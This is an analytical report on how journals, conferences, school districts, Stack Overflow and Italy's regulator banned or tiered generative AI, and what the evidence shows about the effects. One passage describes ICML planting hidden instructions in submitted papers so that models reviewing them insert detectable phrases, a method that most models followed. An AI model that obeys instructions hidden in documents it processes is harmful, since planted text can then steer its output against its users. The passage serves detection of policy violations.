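Most publishers are stricter with reviewers than with authors. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot may breach its confidentiality, and authors expect an expert to judge their work. There is also evidence that AI affects reviewers' judgement. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, which at first made them seem to favour AI-assisted papers.

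AACR banned AI in peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale found that the number of reviews with detected AI text fell in the last quarter of that year, then began to rise again. In 2024, Pangram flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews, or 4.8%.

The size of the initial fall is unclear. The study's abstract reports a fall of more than 50%, but it gives the numbers as 46 and 34, which is a fall of 26%. The larger figure could be correct if it refers to the share of reviews flagged, but only if the total number of reviews grew by almost half in one quarter. That is unlikely, since AACR received roughly 1,800 reviews a quarter both before ChatGPT and in 2024, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

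If the counts are right, they are weak evidence that the ban worked even briefly. A drop from 46 to 34 would happen by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The later rise is clearer, since flagged reviews averaged 87 a quarter in 2024, nearly twice the number before the ban. More reviewers might have used AI without the ban, but AACR had no comparison group that was allowed to use it, so nobody can say how many.

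### Two rules for reviewers at ICML

Before writing its rules for 2026, ICML surveyed people who had reviewed for the conference in 2025. In the survey closest to the final policies, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban on using language models in reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred allowing them. Around 40% said that they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, if they could not use AI to help with writing. Only 74 of the 500 people invited to that survey replied, but the division was wide enough for the organisers to offer both rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*).

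ICML let authors insist on reviewers who did not use AI. Authors who did so and were also reviewers had to be willing to work under the same ban. The organisers never imposed the ban on reviewers who strongly preferred to be allowed to use AI. Reviewers not under the ban could use AI for background and polishing, but not for judging papers.

The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model in 795 reviews despite the ban. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had nominated one of the reviewers caught (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The penalty was severe and also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

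Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews. That total includes many reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the 1% is not a violation rate. The organisers' later study, by Kim, Deng and colleagues, found that the 795 were about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, which implies that the ban covered roughly 53,000 reviews.

The 1.5% is a lower bound, because the hidden instructions mainly caught reviewers who gave a model the paper and copied its answer. In tests, most models followed such instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was also public for almost the entire review period, so reviewers could look for the planted phrases and remove them. Reviewers who asked a chatbot about the paper and then wrote the review themselves would also have broken the ban, but the hidden instructions would not have detected them.

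Correcting for models that did not follow the instructions would raise the rate only to about 1.9%. The other gaps are probably much larger, since 22.5% of the reviewers who said they were under the ban admitted in the anonymous survey to using a language model. All of these reviewers had asked for the ban or said either rule was acceptable, so a conference that imposed a ban on all its reviewers would probably see more violations.

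The same method can't show how well reviewers followed the limited-use rule. A reviewer under that rule could give the paper to a model and ask it to polish the review, which might leave the same marks as asking it to write the whole review. The organisers acted only on marks in reviews written under the ban. They had foreseen a similar problem with AI-text detectors, which are no longer useful for finding violations once polishing is allowed. They also admitted that they could not realistically enforce some conditions, such as using only AI services that protect privacy.

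A flat ban has the advantage of being easier to check, because any trace of AI is a violation, whereas under graduated rules an investigator has to work out what the AI did. But people don't necessarily follow a rule more often because it is easier to check. In ICML's randomised comparison, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under limited permission. The ban changed how some people worked, but about half of the reviews written under it still showed signs of AI.

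### Recording what reviewers do with AI

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, let reviewers use language models for its 2026 reviews if they disclosed it, but warned that they were responsible for any falsehoods and must protect confidentiality. Pangram analysed all 75,800 reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated and more than half as containing signs of AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Fewer than half therefore showed no sign of AI, not far from the 48% in ICML's randomised group under the ban. The two conferences had different reviewers and ran months apart, so this is only weak evidence that the rules made less difference than their wording suggests.

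NeurIPS planned to avoid having to detect AI use in 2026 by supplying the AI itself. Its handbook announced an experiment in which each reviewer could use an approved model for some papers and no AI for others. Under the published design, reviewers get open-ended access to the model for some reviews and more structured guidance for others. The conference logs all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's answers under random identifiers. Senior reviewers then rate the reviews without knowing how they were written.

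This experiment is a good way to learn from a tiered rule. Comparing the same reviewer with and without AI removes most of the selection bias, and the logs directly record AI use that detection software can only estimate. However, the experiment relies on volunteers, and people who know the conference is recording them may use AI more carefully than usual. It also cannot identify reviewers who used a different model on papers for which AI was forbidden.

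### What false accusations cost

To enforce its ban, ICML used a method that missed most violations but almost never flagged an innocent reviewer. Its organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review under the ban, and a person checked every case. NeurIPS instead used a detector that can catch many more violations but has to infer AI use from writing style.

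Such detectors can be very accurate on purely human text. When AACR ran Pangram on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts submitted in 2024 would be false alarms. That share is small only because so many authors used AI. If just 1 author in 200 had used it, nearly a third of the flags would be false at the same error rate.

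Punishing someone for a permitted use is probably the more common injustice. NeurIPS tested for this by asking a language model to edit, rewrite or generate text from ten old papers. The detection software, Pangram, did not flag any of the permitted kinds of editing, but ten papers is a small sample. Software that wrongly flagged one permitted edit in five would still have about an 11% chance of making no errors in ten. The organisers reduced the risk by rejecting papers outright only when the score was very high or there was other evidence, such as a missing declaration.

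The organisers also put the burden of proof on authors. To save one of the 123 doubtful papers, its authors had to supply a version history with drafts from before and after they used AI, and show that the AI had added no new substance. The organisers argued that people who use AI heavily should have to prove they did so responsibly, because otherwise the work of checking would fall to reviewers. That is fair to authors who knew they would need such records, but the policy published before submission had not asked for them, and an honest author who kept only the final file could not comply.

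Enforcing a strict rule on AI text is also likely to put people who write in a second language at more risk than others, whether or not they break it. They have more to gain from using AI, and Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use it. He and Bu warn that detectors may mistake second-language writers' own style for a machine's.

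Human checks can reduce these errors but take time. Thorp wrote in January 2026 that using AI tools to check papers at Science requires "more human effort, not less", because people have to assess the results (Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*). Science, a small group of journals, can do this more easily than a publisher with thousands. *Generative AI in Publishing*, an editors' panel from October 2026, lists how to reasonably assess compliance as one of the practical questions that journals still have to settle.

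When a detector wrongly flags a paper for AI use, the harm depends heavily on the penalty. Under a ban with automatic rejection, the author can lose a publication and their reputation, whereas an editor enforcing a disclosure rule can ask the author to add a sentence to the acknowledgements. Journals with disclosure rules can therefore use imperfect detectors much more freely, though few seem to have used them to check whether authors' declarations are true.

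## What have schools learned from banning AI and from allowing it by steps?

Schools have more trouble detecting AI use than journals, which can scan every paper they receive for signs of it. Students work on many devices, often at home, and companies now build AI into software that schools bought for other purposes. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, both banned ChatGPT soon after its release, moved towards graduated rules, and went back to bans in September 2026. Their return to bans differs from the usual account, in which an institution bans a technology in alarm and later settles on rules.

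### How New York returned to a ban

New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, a few weeks after Los Angeles did. By May, Chancellor David Banks was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential (Mills Rodrigo, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). The block applied to one product and lasted about four months, which was too short to show much about its effects on cheating or learning, even if someone had measured them.

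General rules took far longer. In March 2026 the city proposed guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to each teacher, so the categories did little to separate one student use from another. In Kaplow's terms, the city had written a standard where schools expected a rule, so thousands of teachers would each have had to judge the risks for themselves.

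Parents campaigned against the guidance through the spring. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the 51 council members signed a letter in June objecting that the city had not consulted parents and teachers enough or dealt with data privacy. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft "missed the mark" and put it on hold. On 2 September he and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Hidalgo's analysis for the civic group BetaNYC, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), credits parents' organising with forcing the change.

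New York therefore gave up its graduated rules before trying them. Students had been using AI in the meantime without central guidance, so the city had no record of how the tiers would have worked. Under the part of the March plan that survived, teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work.

### How Los Angeles closed a tier that was already open

Los Angeles is a clearer case because its graduated rule was in force. According to K-12 Dive, students could use approved AI tools under school supervision if they were at least 13, had taken lessons in "digital citizenship" and had reviewed the district's policy on responsible use.

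A list of approved tools offers little protection if an update can add a new one to every laptop. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* (2025) describes a Los Angeles English teacher whose struggling students began to get top marks on tests. He suspected cheating but could not work out how they did it until a student showed him Google Lens, a visual search tool that Google had recently made easier to use in its Chrome browser. This is one teacher's experience and does not show how common such cheating was.

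In June 2026 the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to limit screen time. It did not limit AI, but created a committee to recommend limits. Senior administrators then acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time vote, and banned students from using generative AI. Board members found out at the committee's first meeting on 2 September. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that Kelly Gonez, the committee's chair, had thought the old rule still applied. Another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the ban but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

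The district's chief academic officer justified the ban by calling AI "an emerging technology". Officials do not seem to have cited any results from the years when older students could use AI. Those years could have produced evidence such as which approved tools students used and whether their work improved. In both cities, parents' opposition seems to have done more to change the rules than anything the schools measured.

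### The terms of the two moratoriums

New York bans AI for younger students and sets graduated rules for older ones. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on AI each year. They can use AI in career courses that require it or in one of five pilot programmes. New York forbids "companion" chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, at every age. Los Angeles has a simpler ban that covers every grade.

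| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students under the ban | Nearly 600,000, from two-year-olds to eighth grade | An estimated 378,000, in all grades |
| Scope | Any software that gives students generative AI | Generative AI on district devices |
| Exemptions | Assistive technology for disabled students; necessary tools for students learning English | None reported for students; teachers may use AI |
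| End date | End of the 2026–27 school year, unless the city extends it | End of the 2026–27 school year, though staff told the board "until further notice" |
| Who will study it | A coalition of students, parents, educators, experts and others, due to report in April 2027 | A school board committee, due to make recommendations by the end of the school year |
| Measure or comparison group fixed in advance | None published | None published |

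Campaigners in New York had asked for a two-year ban. Mayor Mamdani said that one year would give the city time to evaluate the policy, and that the city would then extend or amend it based on the results (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). But he did not say which results would lead to an extension and which would end the ban. Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops had the same weakness, and Swiss lawmakers renewed it regardless of what the research found.

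New York plans to judge the policy when the school year ends, but its advisory coalition has to report in April, so it will make its recommendations without a full year of results. The Los Angeles committee has a similar timetable, with its last scheduled meeting on 7 April.

### What New York's pilots can and cannot show

*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the New York City Mayor's Office, limits the pilots to 50,000 high school students and five classes per school. In Quill, one of the programmes, students support claims with evidence from a text. Another, Edia, coaches them through maths problems. The city chose tools that leave the thinking to the student, and Mamdani stressed that none of them is a chatbot.

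Schools will learn little from these pilots about the students under the ban, because a trial with 16-year-olds cannot show whether an AI reading tutor helps a seven-year-old. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study, apart from those sponsored by AI companies, showing that the technology benefits elementary and middle school students. New York cannot run such a study in its own classrooms while the ban lasts.

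Robert Carroll, a state legislator who supports the ban, gave a serious ethical reason for that choice when he objected to "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". New York can also learn from other American districts, most of which still allow AI, much as American officials can learn from British births after mitochondrial donation. But somebody in New York would have to collect that evidence and decide what would count as a good result.

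Even for high schools, the design makes it hard to learn from the pilots. Any school can apply, and officials decide each application separately. Schools that apply probably have more enthusiastic teachers than schools that don't, so comparing the two groups' results would run into the selection problem. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. This would cost little and be fair to the applicants.

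Students will also spend little time on Quill, at most 15 minutes a week, or nine hours over a 36-week school year. Any effect on their reading is likely to be modest, and a small study could easily miss it. Short sessions are a sensible precaution, but they make it more important to choose a precise measure in advance, such as how well students use evidence in an essay.

Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one", but New York City Public Schools is still "developing a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, according to its current policy page, which mentions no comparison group. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which campaigned for the ban, has complained that the policy lacks metrics to judge the tools. Its members want a stricter policy, but researchers who favour AI in schools would have the same reason to ask for metrics.

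The moratorium made the city find out quickly which AI products its schools used. Earlier in the summer, according to a reporter at the press conference, the city had no list of them. To impose the ban, officials identified more than 38 programmes whose AI features they would switch off or remove. The city could have made such a list without a ban, and graduated rules would also have required one.

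### AI inside other software

New York is turning off the AI in products and dropping any product whose AI can't be turned off. A mayoral adviser said this would apply even to Amira, a reading tutor, and to products from HMH, a large publisher of reading lessons. Teachers had little time to prepare. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that, days before classes began, it was still unclear which tools the ban affected.

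Los Angeles relies on Lightspeed, filtering software that blocks any website or app in its "AI tool" category. This works well against a chatbot with its own website, but much less well against AI built into a website that students need for other reasons. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford University, said that generative AI was "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software. Generative AI now helps predict the next word in some messages, lay out slides, translate text and read it aloud. Lee expected odd cases where a teacher could not tell whether the ban covered a tool.

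Google's search engine became the biggest test of schools' AI rules. It shows an AI-written summary, AI Overview, above many of its results and also offers a chatbot, AI Mode. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports that these features completed all 180 homework assignments in the group's tests. Google responded that it could not replicate many of the findings and that its own tests had produced better answers. Better answers would not reassure a teacher worried about students handing in work they did not do.

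Los Angeles banned all generative AI, but for the first months of the ban students could still read AI-written answers on district laptops. At the start of the school year, the district disabled AI Mode but left the AI summaries in place and told students not to interact with them, which is hard to obey when the answer is already at the top of the screen. The summaries disappeared from district devices only in mid-November, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026).

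In August, Google turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, the software through which teachers set and collect work. In early November, after the two cities had announced their bans, it said that it would switch off Gemini and search by default and let schools turn each one back on. According to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*, the change is due to start in January. But a Google vice-president said that AI and search were "deeply integrated" and that students in schools that ban AI would lose access to search.

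Gonez called this "a very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (quoted in Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI and keep the search engine. Los Angeles appears to have removed the summaries with another company's software, and Fairfax County, Virginia, wrote its own browser plug-ins to do the same. It is unclear how long these workarounds will last, since Google could change its search page at any time.

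Districts can also switch search engines. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, said that the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". A district with hundreds of thousands of students can make that threat credibly. Smaller districts depend on the same products but have less bargaining power and fewer technicians.

### Phones and homework

Neither moratorium controls what students do at home on their own devices. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the Los Angeles filter works on a personal laptop only while the student is signed in to a district account. A student can get around the ban by signing out. When a reporter asked about cheating at home, Samuels said that New York would keep supporting teachers and that conversations with parents were important. Neither city announced a way to detect cheating at home.

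Neither city seems to have published a survey of how many students use AI despite its ban, and other surveys give only a rough idea of how large the problem could be. Education Week (2026) reported in July that Common Sense Media had found that 75% of children already used AI when searching for information. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* describes an NPR and Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said that students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and more than half said that their school had given them no guidance on how to handle it. Some of these teachers may have been describing schools with no rule at all, so their answers are weak evidence against either bans or tiers.

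Los Angeles could measure compliance precisely on district devices, where Lightspeed records the use of each app "to the second". The district plans to share this information with families, teachers and the board. A low figure for AI use would show that the filter works, but not that students had stopped using AI for schoolwork, because many may have moved to their phones. An anonymous survey, like the one that ICML gave its reviewers, would help the district find out whether they had stopped, especially if it repeated the survey after the ban.

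New York has also said little about enforcement in classrooms. When asked whether students or teachers who broke the rule would be penalized, Mamdani said he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers to carry it out. This may be enough for products the city buys, since officials can refuse to pay for them. But each school must still decide what to do about a student using a chatbot on a laptop, much as it would under the yellow light.

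### What research says about AI and learning

Some studies have found that personalised AI tutors can improve learning, while others have linked writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking, Axios reports. Only a small share of studies on AI and learning can test cause and effect.

There are few good studies, which supports the parents who say that nobody has shown these tools to be safe and effective. There is equally little evidence that all of them are harmful. The difference between uses is more helpful for writing rules, because it suggests that schools should sort AI by what it does for the student, with practice and explanation in a lower tier and finished answers in a higher one. But a single chatbot can do all of these things, so a rule based on use needs either a supervising teacher or a tool that refuses to write the answer, and New York's pilots have both.

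Schools can't assume that students will use a tool because it is available. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* summarises a Stanford review of AI tutoring, which found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors. In two randomised trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI platform, and the rest averaged only two to five minutes a week. With so little use, such trials are better evidence of whether students will use an AI tutor than of how much it can teach them.

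Together with the survey of children's searches, those figures suggest that students prefer AI that saves them work to AI that gives them more. If so, when a school allows AI and does nothing else, its students will mostly use the kind that saves them work, which is less useful. This is a reason for strict conditions, and it applies to home use, where schools have the least control.

### Parents and educators who disagree

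Parents who sought the bans argue that schools have exposed children to AI before anyone knew its effects. Nicki Petrossi, co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios that one parent had called today's children "the guinea pig generation". A New York council member said he had received dozens of complaints about children talking to AI programmes to learn to read. The case for waiting is fairly strong for young children, because they have years of school left to learn about AI and a year of poor reading lessons may be hard to make up.

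Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group calling for caution, called the objection that AI is now in too many products to ban "a lazy argument". She said restrictions could push companies to remove the worst features. Google's behaviour partly supports her. After the bans, the company switched Gemini from on to off by default, but it refused to offer search without AI. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, hoped a moratorium would lead to ideas for safer products. She preferred to leave such decisions to schools or communities, because views differ so much within a large district.

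Opponents of sweeping bans worry most about losing useful tools. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, said that technology had many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York's exemptions address much of this concern. They also create work, since disabled students usually need a formal support plan that includes the tool. Students who struggle but have no diagnosis may not get a plan.

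Another objection is that a ban does not remove AI from students' lives and may leave them unprepared for it. One educator in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) said that nearly all of his students already had Gemini on their phones, so what mattered was "who is learning to use AI". This argument is more persuasive for 17-year-olds than for seven-year-olds. A ban may also be unfair, because some students have a parent who can teach them to use AI well and others do not. New York's two lessons a year do only a little to address that, and Los Angeles has so far announced less.

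Teachers helped to found New York's moratorium coalition, so the disagreement is not simply between parents and teachers. One of these teachers, Martina Meijer, wants the ban to include high schools because some teenagers use chatbots as a substitute for therapy. A ban on classroom software would barely reduce that danger, which comes mainly from general chatbots on personal devices. Candidates for Chicago's school board are going further than either city by signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

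### Australia's bans and South Australia's chatbot

In early 2023 five Australian states (New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania) blocked ChatGPT in public schools, while South Australia did not. Later that year South Australia's education department ran an eight-week trial of EdChat, a chatbot it had developed with Microsoft. About 1,500 students and 150 teachers in eight secondary schools took part. EdChat filtered harmful material and kept students' data within the department's control, so the state could permit AI without sending students to a commercial website.

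South Australia's eight-week trial in eight schools was long enough to test the filters and see what students asked, but too short to show whether they learned more. The other states had even less direct experience, but they could watch the trial and lost little by waiting a few months.

In October 2023 Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework, which applied from the start of the 2024 school year. The *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) sets out principles on teaching, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. States and schools still decide which tools to allow, so the framework is closer to New York's yellow light than to a detailed set of tiers. New South Wales, which had blocked ChatGPT, began testing its own school chatbot in 2024.

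The Australian bans that gave way to rules thus followed the usual pattern, and South Australia, which had allowed AI, gave the other states a working model to copy. It is much harder to establish whether South Australian students learned more or cheated less in 2023, because students in every state could use ChatGPT at home. Australia also changed the date and the scale of its national school tests that year, which rules out a simple comparison of scores before and after the bans.

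## What happens when a tool already in wide use is suddenly banned?

School systems that banned ChatGPT rarely measured the effects. Two other bans on the chatbot, both imposed in its first four months, gave economists more data. The programmers' site Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT but could not stop anyone from using it elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made ChatGPT unavailable nationwide for four weeks.

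### Stack Overflow's five-day response

Within five days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted thousands of its answers on Stack Overflow. On 5 December 2022 the site's volunteer moderators announced a ban in *Temporary policy* (2022).

Stack Overflow's moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good", as quoted in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*. The answers were very easy to produce, but checking one often required a careful reading by someone who knew the subject. If an answer takes one minute to generate and ten to check, one person can keep ten checkers busy. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes the moderators as saying that the volume had "effectively swamped" their volunteers.

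The ban let moderators punish anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the post was otherwise acceptable. They could look for signs that a machine had written an answer instead of looking for mistakes in it. This saves time only if AI text is easier to recognise than a wrong answer, and it means moderators will sometimes accuse people who wrote their own posts.

In 2023 the company that owns the site stopped accepting that risk. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a post on a sister site, explains that moderators could no longer act on a post on the grounds that it looked AI-generated or that a detector had flagged it. AI answers were acceptable if they met the usual quality standards. Moderators went on strike, and in their letter, *Moderation Strike*, they complained that the company had "de facto allowed" AI content. The company's approach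 protected innocent users better, but it brought back the slow checking that the moderators had introduced the ban to avoid.

Stack Overflow's ban outlasted the dispute and became its final policy. Stack Overflow had said in 2022 that it was still developing that policy, which staff and users would need to discuss. Its *Policy* (2026), in a copy from July, still forbids generative AI in everything except users' profiles, and the title no longer includes the word "temporary". The journal Science, by comparison, replaced its ban after ten months.

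The reasons for the ban also changed. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that the site's help page now says users expect answers from people, and anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere. More accurate models would weaken the 2022 argument about wrong answers but would not affect the newer one.

The same article describes an experiment with a graduated rule on three smaller sites in the company's network, Stack Exchange. An AI drafts answers, but the site hides them until an experienced user checks and approves them. This deals with the original problem more directly than a ban does, because the site controls how many AI answers its volunteers have to check. Users' first reactions were largely negative.

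### Better answers, fewer posts

Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues studied the ban in *Unraveling the Impact*, published in *Information Systems Research*. They compared changes on Stack Overflow with changes on AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that the ban did not cover. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time.

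The ban probably did not cause the fall in posts. The ban began five days after the release of ChatGPT, which gave programmers a reason to stop asking people for help. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT. The comparison with Reddit accounts for this effect only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites equally. Stack Overflow probably lost more users, because it specialises in narrow technical questions that a chatbot can attempt immediately, while people also go to Reddit for opinions and conversation.

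In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched 18 Stack Exchange communities that had banned AI content by April 2023 with similar communities that had not. After the bans, people asked more questions, though a smaller share received a satisfactory answer in the expected time. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology.

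Ma and colleagues did not find that bans reduced the number of questions in technical communities, so ChatGPT itself is a more likely cause of most of Stack Overflow's decline. The evidence is not conclusive, because Stack Overflow gets about eight times as many questions as the next largest site in the network and so has no close match for comparison. The communities that chose a ban may also have already had more trouble with AI answers than those that didn't.

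The finding about longer answers is more convincing. Borwankar and colleagues found no discernible change in the questions, which counts against the rival explanation that people took their easy questions to ChatGPT and left the hard ones, which need longer answers. They argue that contributors try harder to show what they know when a site restricts AI. In an experiment, they gave 440 people scenarios with and without such a restriction and found direct evidence of this behaviour. They also checked their results against Italy's block on ChatGPT, which avoids the overlap in timing because it began months after the chatbot's release. Ma and colleagues similarly found that posts became more informative and sociable after a ban.

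The extra upvotes are weaker evidence that the answers were more accurate. The moderators had banned ChatGPT because its wrong answers looked good, and a voter who doesn't test an answer can only judge how it looks. Neither study estimates how many people secretly kept posting AI answers, so the compliance rate is unknown.

### How Italy got ChatGPT changed

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, that ChatGPT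 produced false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. Reuters reported that OpenAI took the service offline in Italy on 31 March.

On 11 April the Garante adopted nine conditions, which it announced the next day in *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block lifted. The table combines some overlapping conditions.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
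|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data in training, and show this to users before they sign up | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added forms for objecting and for requesting deletion |
| Correct false information about people, or delete their data if it could not | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
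| Base training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest", not on a contract | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Turn away anyone who gave an age under 18 | 30 April | Turned away those under 13, and let older children in if they confirmed a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for proper age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Listed options in May and chose an outside company to do the checks on 29 September |
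| Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, when OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified" the Garante's concerns (Fortune, 2023). The conditions for lifting the block were much clearer than those for ending Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops. OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when, and it could do most of the work in under three weeks.

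OpenAI made modest changes. People could now find out how the company used their data and object to it, but it went on training its models, and a child could pass the age check by lying. OpenAI's letter reporting its changes is dated the day the service returned, which suggests that the Garante relied heavily on the company's own account.

The Garante had the most trouble with the information campaign, which was not due until after the block ended. In May it complained that OpenAI had gone ahead without consulting it, and in June it judged the company's further plans inadequate. It had kept the right to intervene again but did not block the service a second time. A regulator that uses a ban as leverage has to get the changes it cares about most before lifting the ban.

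Blocking ChatGPT did little to help the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learn how it worked. The Garante asked OpenAI about this on 4 April, and the company replied on 19 May, three weeks after the service had returned. The reply covered where the training data came from and how OpenAI tried to limit the personal information in it. The Garante could have asked the same questions without blocking the service.

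Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made the changes voluntarily. That is probably true, but the Garante could have published its conditions in March and threatened a block if OpenAI missed the deadline. OpenAI might not have believed this threat from an authority that had never blocked a chatbot, but if it had, Italian users would have had the same protections without losing the service.

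### The claim that developers' output fell by half

On 20 April 2023, while the block was still in force, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which estimated its effect on programmers' output. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered.

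The 50% refers only to the chance that a developer published a *release*, a version of a program that is ready for other people to install. On an average day, 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of these developers' activity showed no significant change, and developers who listed no organisation showed none on any of the four measures.

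That makes eight tests with one significant result. If the block had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would still be about one in three.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians searched Google more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They suggested that developers had lost time looking for ways around the block. Evasion increased, but these data don't measure what share of Italian users evaded the block. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so evasion was probably easier at home.

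A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the block and four after. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italian developers closed fewer *issues*, the bug reports and requests a project tracks.

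On an average day, about 23% of the developers recorded some productive activity, and the overall estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 4% in that share. This contradicts the claim that output in general fell by half. The estimate for releases could still be right, since a developer can keep working and postpone a release.

The effects differed by experience, which the economists judged by the age of a developer's account. Less experienced developers became more productive. In the first two working days after the ban, they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers' overall output did not change significantly, but they completed fewer routine tasks.

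The 2024 result should replace the earlier headline finding. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that it supersedes their first paper, and it also rests on more developers, more days and broader measures of work. They repeated the analysis for weeks without a block, including the week before Easter 2022, and did not find the same pattern. Some of the results for less experienced developers, especially the one for quality, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

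The reason beginners did better without ChatGPT is less clear. The paper cites a study in which 52% of the chatbot's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time, so beginners may have wasted less time on bad code. Or ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. The first explanation depends on how often the models of early 2023 made mistakes, so the result is a poor guide to what a ban on today's much better models would do. Developers could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type, so the result reflects only the loss of ChatGPT.

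### A large fall in share prices

Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues looked at the stock market instead. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Bertomeu works, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less during the block than similar European shares. Small and new companies did worse than larger, established ones.

A fall of 8.7% is too large to reflect only four weeks without ChatGPT, because a share price reflects many years of expected profits. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit reduces its value by about 0.6%, and a fall of 8.7% equals the loss of more than a year's profit. Investors may have feared that the block would last or that other countries would copy it, or these companies may have had unrelated bad news that month. The GitHub data also provide little evidence that Italian businesses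 suddenly became much less productive.

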